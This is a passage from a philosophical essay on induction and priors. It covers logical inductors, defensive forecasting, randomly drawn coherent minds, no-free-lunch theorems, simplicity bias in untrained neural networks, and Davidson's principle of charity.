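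Vovk and colleagues also ran a simplified version of the method on 1,000 random binary digits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random digits, its forecasts were nearly the same as those of Laplace's rule. When the zeros began, its forecast probability of a 1 fell fairly quickly. Laplace's rule weights all past digits equally, so after all the zeros it would still put that probability at about 25%. When the ones began, the new method's forecasts rose, but slowed around 50%.

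*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), a survey, describes these methods as deriving predictions from "correcting past mistakes" and uses them to obtain many kinds of calibration. An anti-inductive mind that adopted such a method would no longer assign a near-zero chance to red after a long run of red balls. However, it would have to abandon its own prior's forecasts, and that prior might give it no reason to do so.

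### A market in sentences

Bets that outcomes settle can also discipline beliefs about mathematics. Probability theory treats a reasoner as though it already knew every logical fact. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then this follows from any statement whatever, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent mind must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. No mind with limited time to calculate can manage that for every digit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, propose a standard that a computer program can meet. It works like a stock market:

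1. Each day, the reasoner sets prices between $0 and $1 for sentences in a formal language. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a credence of 0.75.
2. A slow process publishes theorems. For instance, by day n it might have published everything that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove in n characters or fewer.
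3. Traders are programs that buy and sell at these prices. On day n, a trader's running time may be at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ steps. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices.
4. The value of a trader's holdings depends on which sentences are true. Each day, one calculates it for every assignment of truth values that is logically compatible with the theorems published so far.

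A trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader (one that runs in polynomial time) exploits it.

Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem is proved, the trader's possible loss grows by 50 cents a day. After that, every share is worth a dollar under every remaining truth assignment, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, and the trader has exploited the market.

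Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all efficient traders and limits each one's losses by scaling down any trade that could exceed a budget. It then combines the traders into a single firm, giving those further down the list exponentially smaller weights. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too.

Each day, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because of what happens under a simple adjustment, which raises the price of every sentence the firm would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost a full dollar and sells only shares that cost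 nothing, so it can't profit no matter which sentences are true. The algorithm approximates these prices closely enough that the firm gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. Its total gains never exceed a dollar, so no trader on the list exploits the market. This is essentially the defensive forecaster's method, applied to many sentences at once.

### What the prices learn

Most proofs of theorems about logical inductors show that a simple trader could exploit the prices if they lacked some good property.

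| Property of the prices | Trader who would profit without it |
|---|---|
| The price of each sentence converges | Buys a share whenever the price is below 40 cents, say, and sells it above 60 |
| If exactly one of several sentences is true, their prices come to sum to $1 | Buys one share of each when the sum is too low, and sells one of each when it is too high |
| If a program can quickly list a series of theorems, their prices approach $1, often long before anyone proves them | Buys the next theorem while it is cheap and waits for the proof |
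| The price of a sentence that the axioms can't refute doesn't sink to zero | Spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents when it falls below 1/4, and so on |

The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, so the process produces the probabilistic coherence that a Bayesian assumes from the start. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the early pricing of theorems to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced brilliant results, often without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could trust new ones before he could check them.

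The calibration theorem concerns sentences that the axioms eventually prove or refute. If the share of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80%. When a sequence of sentences looks random to every efficient trader, the prices approach the frequency of true sentences in the sequence. For example, a logical inductor will assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7, if there is no quick way to predict such digits.

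The
condition that the share of true sentences settles down is necessary. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block are true if a particular remote digit of π, different for each block, is even, and false otherwise. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence, but each new block is about nine times as long as all the earlier ones combined, so the overall share of true sentences keeps swinging. Calibration then holds only at some moments, although these recur forever. The guarantee is stronger if the reasoner can learn how each guess turned out before making the next.

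Logical inductors also come to trust their own future beliefs. Roughly, for any probability p,

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) is above p) ≥ p,

with an error that shrinks over time. If a logical inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of a claim, it now gives that claim at least about 95%, even if it currently considers it unlikely. It handles awkward sentences about itself too. For a series of sentences that each state "on day n, my price will be below 80 cents", the prices approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell on which side they will fall.

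This self-trust resembles reflective coherence, since the reasoner expects further thinking to improve its beliefs. A Bayesian who trusts a terrible prior also expects this. But when the axioms prove or disprove a claim, a logical inductor's prices for it converge to the right answer, so its trust is justified in the long run.

### Ignorant and informed bookmakers

The bookmaker in Ramsey and de Finetti's argument must win in every possible case, so he can exploit only contradictions among the mind's prices and needs no information that the mind lacks. A trader in the market for sentences has to profit only in the cases that the published results have not yet ruled out.

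Garrabrant and colleagues note that the process could publish observations instead of theorems, such as the contents of a webcam image. Suppose it publishes the colours of balls drawn from an urn, and every ball is red. The backward learner sells tickets on red for 1/2 of a dollar, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. A trader who buys one ticket each time pays $6.49 for the first thousand and collects $1,000. The classical bookmaker can't guarantee any profit from the same learner, because the learner's probabilities are coherent.

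The trader needed no inside information. If every ball had been white, the same strategy would have lost $993.51. The list of efficient traders includes some who bet on repetition and some who bet against it, and the outcomes determine which of them have money left to influence the prices. The reasoner is therefore no more accurate than its source of outcomes. If a careless referee recorded every red ball as white, the traders who predicted the referee's mistakes would succeed.

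Demski connects logical induction with radical probabilism, a view associated with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Radical probabilism drops the requirement that a mind change its credences only by conditioning on observations, so thinking for longer can also justify changing them. The mind must still avoid being exploited through bets, but somebody has to specify which bets are fair, since a bookmaker who already knows the outcome can take money from anyone. Demski argues that the logical induction criterion came before the algorithm and explains a list of properties that would otherwise look unconnected. This is a reply to the objection that the betting argument adds nothing of substance and that polynomial time is a convenient limit chosen because an algorithm can handle it. The reply seems a good defence of the criterion as an organising idea. But Demski also accepts that convergence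 and calibration require conditions beyond the axioms of probability, which here include traders who can profit from the outcomes.

### Early errors and bets that nobody settles

The guarantees concern only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on finitely many days. One could set every price to zero for the first billion days, and the market would still meet the criterion. A mind with a finite life could therefore satisfy the criterion and be wrong about everything it ever considered.

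No program can calculate how long the errors will last, either. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and any margin, and compute a day after which the price must be within that margin of $1. The price of an unprovable sentence stays some distance below $1, so checking smaller and smaller margins would eventually identify the sentence as unprovable. A search through all proofs would eventually find any provable sentence. Running both searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues regard their algorithm as a theoretical model and call its running time abysmal. The algorithm gives exponentially small weights to traders far down its list, much as a bad prior gives a small weight to the truth.

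Some bets never pay out because the axioms can neither prove nor refute the sentence. If the axioms prove that at least one of two such sentences is true, a trader can still buy ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, so prices that low can't last. Prices of 90 and 10 cents would satisfy this constraint in either order. A sentence that the axioms can't refute also keeps a price above a minimum that depends on the length of its shortest description. The criterion leaves the price open within such limits.

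The consistency of arithmetic is an example. A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic learns to expect no proof of a contradiction within any length that a program can specify. If the axioms are consistent, each of these expectations is eventually confirmed. But the axioms then can't prove that no contradiction will ever turn up, so the probability the inductor gives that general claim always stays below 1.

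Bets on what would happen if an agent acted differently can also remain unsettled. The version of AIXI with a dogmatic prior believes that it will lose all future reward if it disobeys, so it never disobeys. A trader's bet that this belief is false would therefore never be settled.

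## What a randomly drawn mind would believe

The backward learner and the agent with the dogmatic prior are single examples that theorists built to fail. Yudkowsky's question about minds generated at random is what share of them would be incorrect after each had settled into reflective coherence. The answer depends on the rule for drawing a mind, and some rules are simple enough to work through completely.

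### From "some" to "most"

Yudkowsky's argument about the minds that a trillion bits can specify supports claims that at least one such mind has a given property. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* he applies it to persuasion. Suppose a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts when that mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build an almost identical mind in which, at that moment, a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and sets the output to −3 volts. So for every argument, there is at least one possible mind that it doesn't convince.

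The example doesn't show how many minds are like this. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later reference article, adds that people can still think about properties that most mind designs might have. But it gives no method for finding those properties.

Readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on justification used something like the grey man to try to work out what proportion of possible minds are inductive. A device that reverses a mind's forecasts, so that 80% becomes 20%, would turn a mind that uses Laplace's rule into one that uses the backward rule, and vice versa. Every inductive mind would then have an anti-inductive partner, and one reader concluded that there must be exactly as many of each.

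Pairing minds off doesn't establish proportions when there are infinitely many of them. Every whole number can be paired with its square, yet only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are squares. The share also depends on the order of counting. Yampolskiy describes a procedure that would list all minds by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that encode a mind. The share of inductive minds among the first N on his list might approach a limit as N grows, but a different ordering of the same minds could give any other share, just as the whole numbers can be listed with a square in every second place. Belot's typical sequences and Freedman's typical priors don't give a proportion either, because topology identifies negligible sets without supplying probabilities.

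### A mind made of random forecasts

A prior over sequences of 0s and 1s can be written as a tree. The first fork holds the probability that the first digit is 1, the next two hold the probability that the second digit is 1 after a 1 and after a 0, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of the branches along a path gives the probability of that sequence, so any numbers between 0 and 1 at the forks make a coherent prior. We can draw a coherent mind at random by picking the number at every fork independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

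Now fix the sequence that actually occurs. If u is the probability that the mind gives to the digit that comes next, its average squared error is

E[(1 − u)²] = 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3.

The 1/4 is the error from forecasting 1/2, which is the average value of u. The 1/12 is the variance of u, the error added by departing from 1/2 at random. Measured in bits, the average loss is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 per digit, compared with exactly 1 for a forecaster who always says 50%.

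Some of these minds beat the constant forecaster by luck, but fewer do so as the number of digits grows. Half of them beat it on one digit, about 19% over ten digits, and only about one in 500 over a hundred. The claim that most coherent minds are wrong is therefore true of this draw in a strong sense, since nearly all of them do worse than a forecaster who knows nothing.

These minds also never improve. The number at the thousandth fork doesn't depend on the 999 digits before it, so the thousandth forecast is no better than the first. They are badly calibrated too. If half the digits in the sequence are 1s, then when such a mind gives a digit a 90% chance of being 1, it is a 1 only about half the time.

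None of this would lead the mind to revise its prior, because like any coherent mind, it expects its own next forecast to score best. It expects a squared error of u(1 − u) on each digit, which averages 1/6, but its actual squared error averages 1/3.

If a thousand of these minds pooled their forecasts, the average would be close to 50% at every fork. That average would be more accurate than nearly all of the minds because it would approximate the maximum-entropy prior, but that prior doesn't learn from evidence either.

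### Letting beliefs settle

Yudkowsky imagines minds that become coherent only after somebody has generated them. A small model shows what this settling can achieve. Draw a mind's credence in A and its credence in not-A independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and call them x and y. If A is true, the mind's Brier score is (1 − x)² + y², which averages 2/3. The mind then notices that its credences don't sum to 1, and moves to the nearest pair that does. Its new credence in A is

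c = (1 + x − y)/2,

and its average score falls to 7/12.

| | Average Brier score | Minds that score worse than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before settling | 0.667 | 61% |
| After settling | 0.583 | 50% |
| Credence of 1/2 in both | 0.500 | None |

Settling never worsens a mind's score in this model, as the dominance theorem implies. The score falls by (x + y − 1)²/2 whether A is true or false. But settling doesn't change which side a mind favours, because c is above 1/2 exactly when x was above y, so half the minds still favour the falsehood. Over 100 unrelated questions, about 98% of the settled minds do worse than one that gives 1/2 to everything.

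A mind might use a cleverer procedure than moving to the nearest coherent pair. As long as the procedure treats A and not-A alike, so that swapping the starting credences swaps the final ones, the average final credence in A is 1/2. The average score is then 1/2 plus twice the variance of that credence, so it can't fall below 1/2 however long the mind reflects.

Real reflection would involve thousands of connected beliefs, and a mind might drop one because it clashes with many others. The limit still applies if every starting system of beliefs is as probable as its mirror image and the procedure treats the two alike. Minds can do better on average only if the starting draw already favours the truth or they have some contact with outcomes.

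### Averaging over worlds

Unlike the calculations so far, which average over minds in a fixed world, the no-free-lunch theorems average over worlds for a fixed mind. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) discusses a version that Wolpert proved in 1996 for learners that see some labelled examples and then label new ones yes or no. Every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen examples right on average when all possible labellings have equal weight.

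The result depends on giving every sequence equal weight. Goldblum and colleagues illustrate this assumption with a sequence that begins with a million 1s. Under equal weights, the next digit is still as likely to be a 0 as a 1. Laplace's rule now gives another 1 a probability of almost 1, so its average squared error is nearly 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecaster. Learning therefore makes forecasts worse under this assumption, as a mind with the maximum-entropy prior expects.

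Another no-free-lunch theorem does not require weighting all tasks equally. For every learner, there is some task on which it probably does badly and another learner does perfectly. Each mind would therefore probably do badly in some possible world, but the theorem does not establish how often a mind would meet such a world.

Goldblum and colleagues then prove their own version, which explains why learning fails on random labels. A string is compressible if a program shorter than the string can print it. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are too few short programs. An accurate classifier could be used to compress the labels, so on nearly all random labellings no classifier of moderate size can do much better than chance. With a million random yes-or-no labels, for example, a classifier that takes 1,000 bits to describe can almost never reduce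 the average loss by more than about a thousandth of a bit per label.

The data people collect are very different from uniformly random data. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the program needed to unpack it. Text drawn uniformly at random would have less than a 1 in 10^1,292,913,987 chance of compressing that far. When they shuffled the text, the compressed size rose to 836.7 megabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the text.

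This is overwhelming evidence against equal weights for anyone who gives some weight to an alternative. A mind with the maximum-entropy prior gives no weight to any alternative, and would regard the compressible reviews as a coincidence with no bearing on the next review. For everyone else, Wolpert's theorem doesn't support the claim that most minds would be wrong in this world, but it implies that nobody can show inductive minds to be better than others without assuming something about which worlds are likely.

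### Minds drawn as programs

We can randomly draw the program that produces a mind's forecasts instead of drawing the forecasts themselves. If we toss a coin for each bit, any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). Suppose the program prints the sequence that the mind expects to see, and 50 bits are enough to print 1,000 alternating digits. The probability of drawing a mind that expects those digits is then at least 2⁻⁵⁰, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ if we draw the digits directly by coin toss. Drawing programs at random therefore makes simple patterns far more likely than drawing digits at random.

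Yet almost all of these minds are still wrong about an alternating world, because 2⁻⁵⁰ is less than one in a quadrillion. Each is committed to one sequence, so it can't learn from evidence. A mind with the length-weighted prior has the same tendency towards simplicity but does much better, because it considers all the programs at once and drops those that don't match the digits.

If the program is instead a rule for turning past observations into a forecast, it can be short without favouring simple patterns. The formulas for Laplace's rule and the backward rule differ by one letter and are equally long, so a draw weighted by length is about as likely to produce one as the other.

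More generally, suppose that a reversing device like the one in the readers' argument adds ten bits to any program. If a forecasting rule's weight halves with every bit of its shortest program, the reversed rule has at least 1/1,024 of the original's weight. This applies to every rule in a group, so the reversed group has at least 1/1,024 of the original group's total weight. Reversing twice restores the original, so the original group also has at least 1/1,024 of the reversed group's weight. Therefore, neither the group of Laplacian minds nor the group of their reversals can be vanishingly rare compared with the other. But either group could still outweigh the other by up to 1,024 to 1, and this argument doesn't show which has more weight.

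### How far a prior can favour complexity

In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky also imagines minds with anti-Occamian priors, under which simpler theories are less likely to be correct. One commenter on the essay objected that no such prior is possible. The commenter argued that theories can only get so simple but can always get more complicated, so their probabilities must shrink towards zero as complexity grows in order to sum to 1. The commenter concluded that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories, is a logical necessity.

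*What is an anti-Occamian prior?*, a later discussion on LessWrong, gives a numerical example of the argument. Suppose a 13-bit hypothesis has a probability of 0.01%. At most 9,999 others can be at least as probable. If the longest of those is 27 bits long, every hypothesis of 28 bits or more is less probable than the 13-bit one. The same reasoning applies to any hypothesis with a positive probability.

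The proof is correct, but it permits priors that favour complexity across a very large range of hypotheses. Steven Byrnes replied with a prior that makes the more complex hypotheses more likely among the N simplest, for some absurdly large N, and leaves a tiny remainder for everything else. No mind would ever reach the point where the preference reverses, though Byrnes wondered whether a brain of limited size could implement such a prior. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in the earlier discussion. He conceded that an anti-Occamian prior is harder to define than the backward rule, but said that a mind considering only finitely many possibilities can favour the more complex ones.

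A mind can also give each simple hypothesis a higher prior probability than each complex one and still expect the truth to be complex. Suppose a mind gives 0.1% to each length from 1 to 1,000 bits, split equally among the hypotheses of that length. Each 10-bit hypothesis then gets a probability of about one in a million, and each 20-bit hypothesis about one in a billion. But there are so many longer hypotheses that the mind is 98% sure the truth takes more than 20 bits.

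Another commenter on the 2008 essay made the more basic objection that the weights must eventually shrink under any ordering of the hypotheses, even one unrelated to simplicity. If that is all Occam's razor means, nobody can fail to use it. This objection seems right to me. The same limit applies to someone who ranks theories by the number of vowels in their names, so it can't explain why a preference for simple theories works.

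In the LessWrong discussion, John Wentworth describes a world that would suit an anti-Occamian mind. At every step, it outputs the opposite of what a reasoner with the length-weighted prior predicts. A mind that believed it lived there would expect any theory with a good record to fail next time. Wentworth suggests financial markets as a possible real example. His world is easy to describe, but no program can simulate it because no program can compute the length-weighted prior. That prior therefore gives his world no weight.

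Wentworth adds that in a world like ours such a mind would usually be wrong, and that its failures would make it more confident. This is true of the backward learner, but a mind that believed the simplest prediction *always* fails would have to give up that belief the first time such a prediction came true.

### Untrained neural networks

Researchers have also drawn learners at random and measured their behaviour. A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights, which training normally adjusts. Testing untrained networks with random weights shows which behaviours the design makes more likely before any training data are used.

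Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible inputs, and so 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. A function picked uniformly at random would almost certainly look like noise. The researchers instead drew the network's weights at random 100 million times and measured each function's complexity by how well its list of 128 answers compressed. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had found in 2018 that the probability of a function falls exponentially with its complexity in networks like these, and Mingard and colleagues wanted to vary the strength of this bias toward simple functions.

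They did so by drawing the weights of some networks from a wider range. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. With a narrow range, each has a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, so the draw is about equally likely to give any level of complexity. With the widest range, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions had a probability of around 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and most of the networks drawn computed complex functions.

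Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on half the inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other half. Networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the correct function was simple, but both kinds did poorly when it was very complex. A learner that picked uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half did no better than chance.

Language models have a similar bias, though it is weak before training. Goldblum and colleagues used untrained copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to generate sequences made up of two symbols. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000... scores 1 and 0101... scores 2. Among sequences of ten symbols, simpler ones were exponentially more likely. For sequences of 100 symbols, the averages were as follows.

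| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniform random draw | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 before training (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Smallest GPT-2 after training | 60.81 |
| Medium GPT-2 after training | 48.41 |
| Largest GPT-2 after training | 46.34 |

With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between 98.36 and 98.00 is far too large to be chance, but it is tiny compared with the effect of training. A bias can make very simple sequences many times more likely and barely change the average, because such sequences are so rare without it. Goldblum and colleagues also found that untrained models can guess the next symbol of a short sequence when the sequence is simple. By Wolpert's theorem, their average accuracy over all sequences is exactly 50%, so they must do correspondingly worse on the others.

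The strength and direction of the bias depend on the network's design. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave many kinds of network random weights and evaluated each one on a grid of inputs to see what function it computed. Networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for any negative input, almost always computed smooth, simple functions, regardless of the number of layers or the size of the weights. With other units, such as sine waves, the functions became much more complex as the weights or the number of layers increased. Adding more units per layer made no difference. Changing the units also changed the complexity of an untrained GPT-2's output.

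Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its pictures looked like white noise, and although they could train it, it was practically useless. Chiang and colleagues had earlier drawn random weights, kept the networks that happened to fit some training data, and found that these often did well on new data too, without the usual training. Teney and colleagues could reproduce this finding with ordinary networks but not with the unbiased one.

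A bias towards simplicity helps only if the truth is simple in the same sense. ReLU networks learned the easiest version of a task involving remainders after division. On harder versions, they could fit every training example but still fail on new ones, while some networks with a suitable bias towards complexity succeeded. In another experiment, a band of colour beside each handwritten digit was correlated with the correct answer during training. Networks with the strongest preference for simplicity relied on the colour and ignored the digit.

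The bias also doesn't make an untrained network accurate. Teney and colleagues drew weights from ranges symmetric around zero. Changing the sign of every weight in the last layer, along with its constant term, reverses the sign of the output, so every function was exactly as likely as its opposite. If a positive output means yes and a negative one means no, untrained networks get half of any set of questions right on average. The bias toward simplicity made some pairs of opposite functions more likely than others, but only training on data could make one function in a pair more likely than its opposite.

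These networks are not a neutral sample of possible minds, because researchers have spent decades looking for designs that work on real data. Teney and colleagues think ReLUs and similar components are probably popular because of that search. The experiments are good evidence that a randomly drawn network can favour simplicity before any training, but weak evidence about how often this would happen if nobody had looked for designs that learn well.

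### Whether any draw is natural

One could object that all these distributions are arbitrary, since even a uniform distribution depends on which quantity is made uniform. Teney and colleagues compare this to choosing a point by its coordinates. If somebody picks points in a circular field by choosing a direction and a distance from the centre, both uniformly, half of the points will fall within half the radius, compared with only a quarter if every square metre is equally likely.

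Priors have the same problem, since more than one way of drawing them could be called uniform. For sequences of ten binary digits, we could draw the numbers at the forks of the tree uniformly, as before. Or we could draw the probabilities of the 1,024 complete sequences uniformly from all the ways of dividing a total of 1 among them. In the second draw, the first forecast is the sum of 512 of those probabilities, so it is nearly always within a few percentage points of 50%. A typical mind from the first draw starts much further from 50%.

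Weighting programs by length doesn't remove the choice, because the lengths depend on the programming language. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that a suitable language can put any finite set of hypotheses in any order, even after any finite amount of data. For example, a language could use the single bit 0 to mean "a thousand red balls, then white forever" and add a 1 to the front of every ordinary description. If "red forever" takes 20 bits in the ordinary language, it takes 21 in this one. After a thousand red balls, a mind with this prior favours the switch to white over "red forever" by about a million to one.

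That language looks contrived only from the standpoint of another language. Muhlstein argues that no language is simplest in itself, since each one makes its own descriptions short and needs extra code to simulate the others. He doesn't conclude that learning is impossible. The next red ball rules out the strange hypothesis, and the mind can then learn the truth, like any other mind that gives the truth some weight.

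Some results hold for a whole class of distributions, so they don't depend on an arbitrary choice within that class. If the average forecast over the draw is 1/2 at every step, then on every sequence the average squared error is 1/4 plus the variance of the forecasts. Both uniform draws meet this condition, as does any draw that makes each mind as likely as its reversal. The table compares several draws.

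| Rule for drawing a mind | Average squared error | Do the minds learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecast uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.333 | No |
| Each forecast 0 or 1 by coin toss | 0.500 | No |
| Probabilities of all ten-digit sequences drawn uniformly | 0.250 on the first digit, rising to 0.333 on the tenth | No |
| Laplace's rule or the backward rule by coin toss | 0.250 on the first digit, approaching 0.500 if every digit is the same | Half of them do |
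| Random positive weights on all computable sequences | Approaches 0 if the true sequence is computable | Yes, eventually |

When a coin toss assigns each mind either Laplace's rule or its reverse, the average score is a poor guide to any one mind's accuracy. After a thousand identical digits, half the minds are almost perfectly accurate and the other half are almost completely wrong. A poor average doesn't imply that most minds are wrong, and a claim about most minds requires knowing how the scores are distributed. We can make such a claim about the uniform tree because nearly all of its minds end up with similar total scores.

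The draw in the last row gives the opposite answer from the uniform tree. It lists all computable sequences in order of their shortest programs and divides the prior among them by stick-breaking, with each sequence getting a fraction of the remaining prior drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With probability 1, every sequence gets some weight. If the true sequence is computable, then practically every mind in the draw converges to it, and the claim that most coherent minds are wrong is false in the long run.

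A randomly drawn mind has only a very weak guarantee of accuracy over a finite life. A sequence whose shortest program has 100 bits comes somewhere around number 2¹⁰⁰ on the list, where stick-breaking has typically reduced its weight to about 1 in 2 to the power of 1.8 × 10³⁰. The upper limit on the mind's total loss is therefore about 1.8 × 10³⁰ bits, compared with about 100 bits for a mind with the length-weighted prior. The mind could learn much faster than this limit guarantees, since a few hundred digits may rule out most of the sequences ahead of the true one. But its speed depends on which sequences come early in the list, and Muhlstein's result shows that someone can choose a language that puts any finite number of misleading sequences first.

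## Whether a mind could be mostly wrong

All of these calculations treat the numbers from a random draw as a mind's degrees of belief. The philosopher Donald Davidson's *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983) gives a reason to doubt that they are beliefs. He argued that an interpreter can read a creature's states as beliefs only by finding them largely true. If he was right, a coherent mind that is wrong about almost everything can't exist, and a draw that seems to produce one has produced something without beliefs.

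### Charity

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines working out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from only the physical facts about him. Suppose Karl shouts "Ionlay!" whenever a lion appears. The word might mean "lion" and Karl is right, or it might mean "rabbit" and Karl keeps mistaking lions for rabbits. An interpreter can assign any meaning to any word by attributing suitable mistakes to Karl.

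Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which tells the interpreter to assume that Karl is consistent and, in plain cases, right by the interpreter's own standards. He thought this was more than a convenience, because if Karl's supposed beliefs about lions include that they are small, eat grass and live in burrows, it becomes doubtful that they are about lions. Ward (1989) argues in *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument* that "most" can't mean a count of beliefs here, because a person might have infinitely many true beliefs and infinitely many false ones. The agreement that matters is on beliefs that many other beliefs depend on.

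The principle of charity by itself secures agreement between interpreter and speaker, not the truth of what they agree on. Jonathan Bennett objected that an interpreter whose own beliefs were mostly false could understand somebody who shared them. Colin McGinn added that a belief may get its content from its place in a pattern of beliefs even if none of those beliefs is true.

Also, what an interpreter must assume may not be true. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, describes the "bold conjecture" that would rule this out, according to which an ideal interpreter's verdict about what someone believes can't differ from the facts. Someone who rejects that conjecture can accept charity as good advice for translators and still think that Karl might be wrong about almost everything.

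### Causes that two creatures share

Davidson's further argument, in *Externalisms*, ties beliefs to the world through their causes. It starts from the idea that a simple perceptual belief is about whatever normally causes it. But the sight of a cow has a long chain of causes, including the cow, the light, the image on the retina and, eventually, the Big Bang. To pick one out, Davidson adds a second creature looking at the same cow, a method he calls triangulation. The two creatures don't share photons or nerve signals, and their causal chains meet at the cow.

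Each creature must also connect the other's reactions with the cow. If A usually says "cow" only when B sees a cow too, B can notice when A says it in response to a fake one. A solitary creature that treats real and fake cows alike just has a habit that covers both. Davidson considers triangulation necessary but not sufficient for thought, since a thinker must also understand that it could be mistaken.

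Davidson's case against massive error comes from the way children learn their first words. A child begins by linking a sound with a sight. If the teacher mistakenly points at fake cows while saying "cow", the child hasn't acquired a false belief about cows, because for this child the word means the things the teacher pointed at. The child can make mistakes only once the word has a meaning. Davidson concludes that nobody can be generally mistaken about the aspects of the world they learned to think about in this way.

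Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, asks whether a second creature could make thoughts with content possible if a solitary creature can't have them. Davidson himself says that sunflowers turning together towards the sun follow no rule. This doubt doesn't seem to affect the argument about first words, which depends only on the claim that the history of learning fixes what a word means.

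### An interpreter who knows everything

In 1977 Davidson published an argument meant to rule out shared error as well. It goes roughly like this:

1. Imagine an interpreter who knows everything about the world.
2. To interpret Karl, she must use charity, and so find that most of his beliefs agree with hers.
3. All her beliefs are true, so most of Karl's are true.

Foley and Fumerton (1985), in *Davidson's theism?*, objected that such an interpreter may exist only in some other possible world, in which case the argument shows at most that people are mostly right in that world. One can reply by asking what she would find if she examined Karl as he is, in his actual surroundings. Her presence needn't affect whether there is a lion in front of him.

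That reply leaves the second step unsupported. An omniscient interpreter already knows what causes each of Karl's states and what he would do in any situation, so it isn't obvious that she needs charity. Davidson retracted the argument twenty-two years after publishing it. *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* (2009) later defended a repaired version, attributing the original's implausibility to the suggestion that she would use the same methods as a fallible interpreter.

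Ward defends a version of the argument in which we interpret the omniscient interpreter. We can make sense of such an interpreter, so we could in principle interpret her. Interpretation requires largely shared beliefs, so ours must be largely true. Bennett reversed the argument, arguing that we can make sense of her and also of our being mostly wrong, so interpretation doesn't require largely shared beliefs. Ward answers that Bennett assumes what he needs to prove. But Bennett could say the same about the premise that interpretation requires agreement, so appealing to an omniscient interpreter adds little for anyone who already doubted the principle of charity.

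McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if charity were built into interpretation, sceptical worries about the external world would never arise, a consequence he considers absurd. This argument is less convincing, because people can worry about things that turn out to be impossible.

### Reasonable errors

Lewis requires less truth in a person's beliefs than Davidson does. Under his improved principle of charity, there must be a common inductive method that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly Karl's beliefs. An interpreter should therefore ascribe to Karl the errors she would have made in his place. Dorst's student with the outdated geography textbook easily meets this condition. So might a man whose family had staged everything he ever saw, though most of his beliefs about his life would be false.

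Lewis also requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, and that the translation of his language follow a finite set of rules, preferably simple ones. There may be no set of beliefs that meets all the requirements, so Karl "might have no beliefs, desires, or meanings at all".

### Applying this to random draws

Some minds that look completely wrong might turn out to be right. One example is the mirror image of a good forecaster, with every probability reversed. If an interpreter translates the mirror image's "rain" as "no rain", and reverses every other prediction in the same way, the translated forecasts match the good forecaster's exactly, and the mirror image looks like an accurate forecaster with an odd language.

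The mirror's behaviour could count against that translation. Suppose it leaves its umbrella at home on days when, under that translation, it predicts rain. The interpreter can keep the translation and say that the mirror likes getting wet, which is more charitable about its beliefs. Or, to be more charitable about its desires, she can go back to the first translation, on which it wants to stay dry and is always mistaken.

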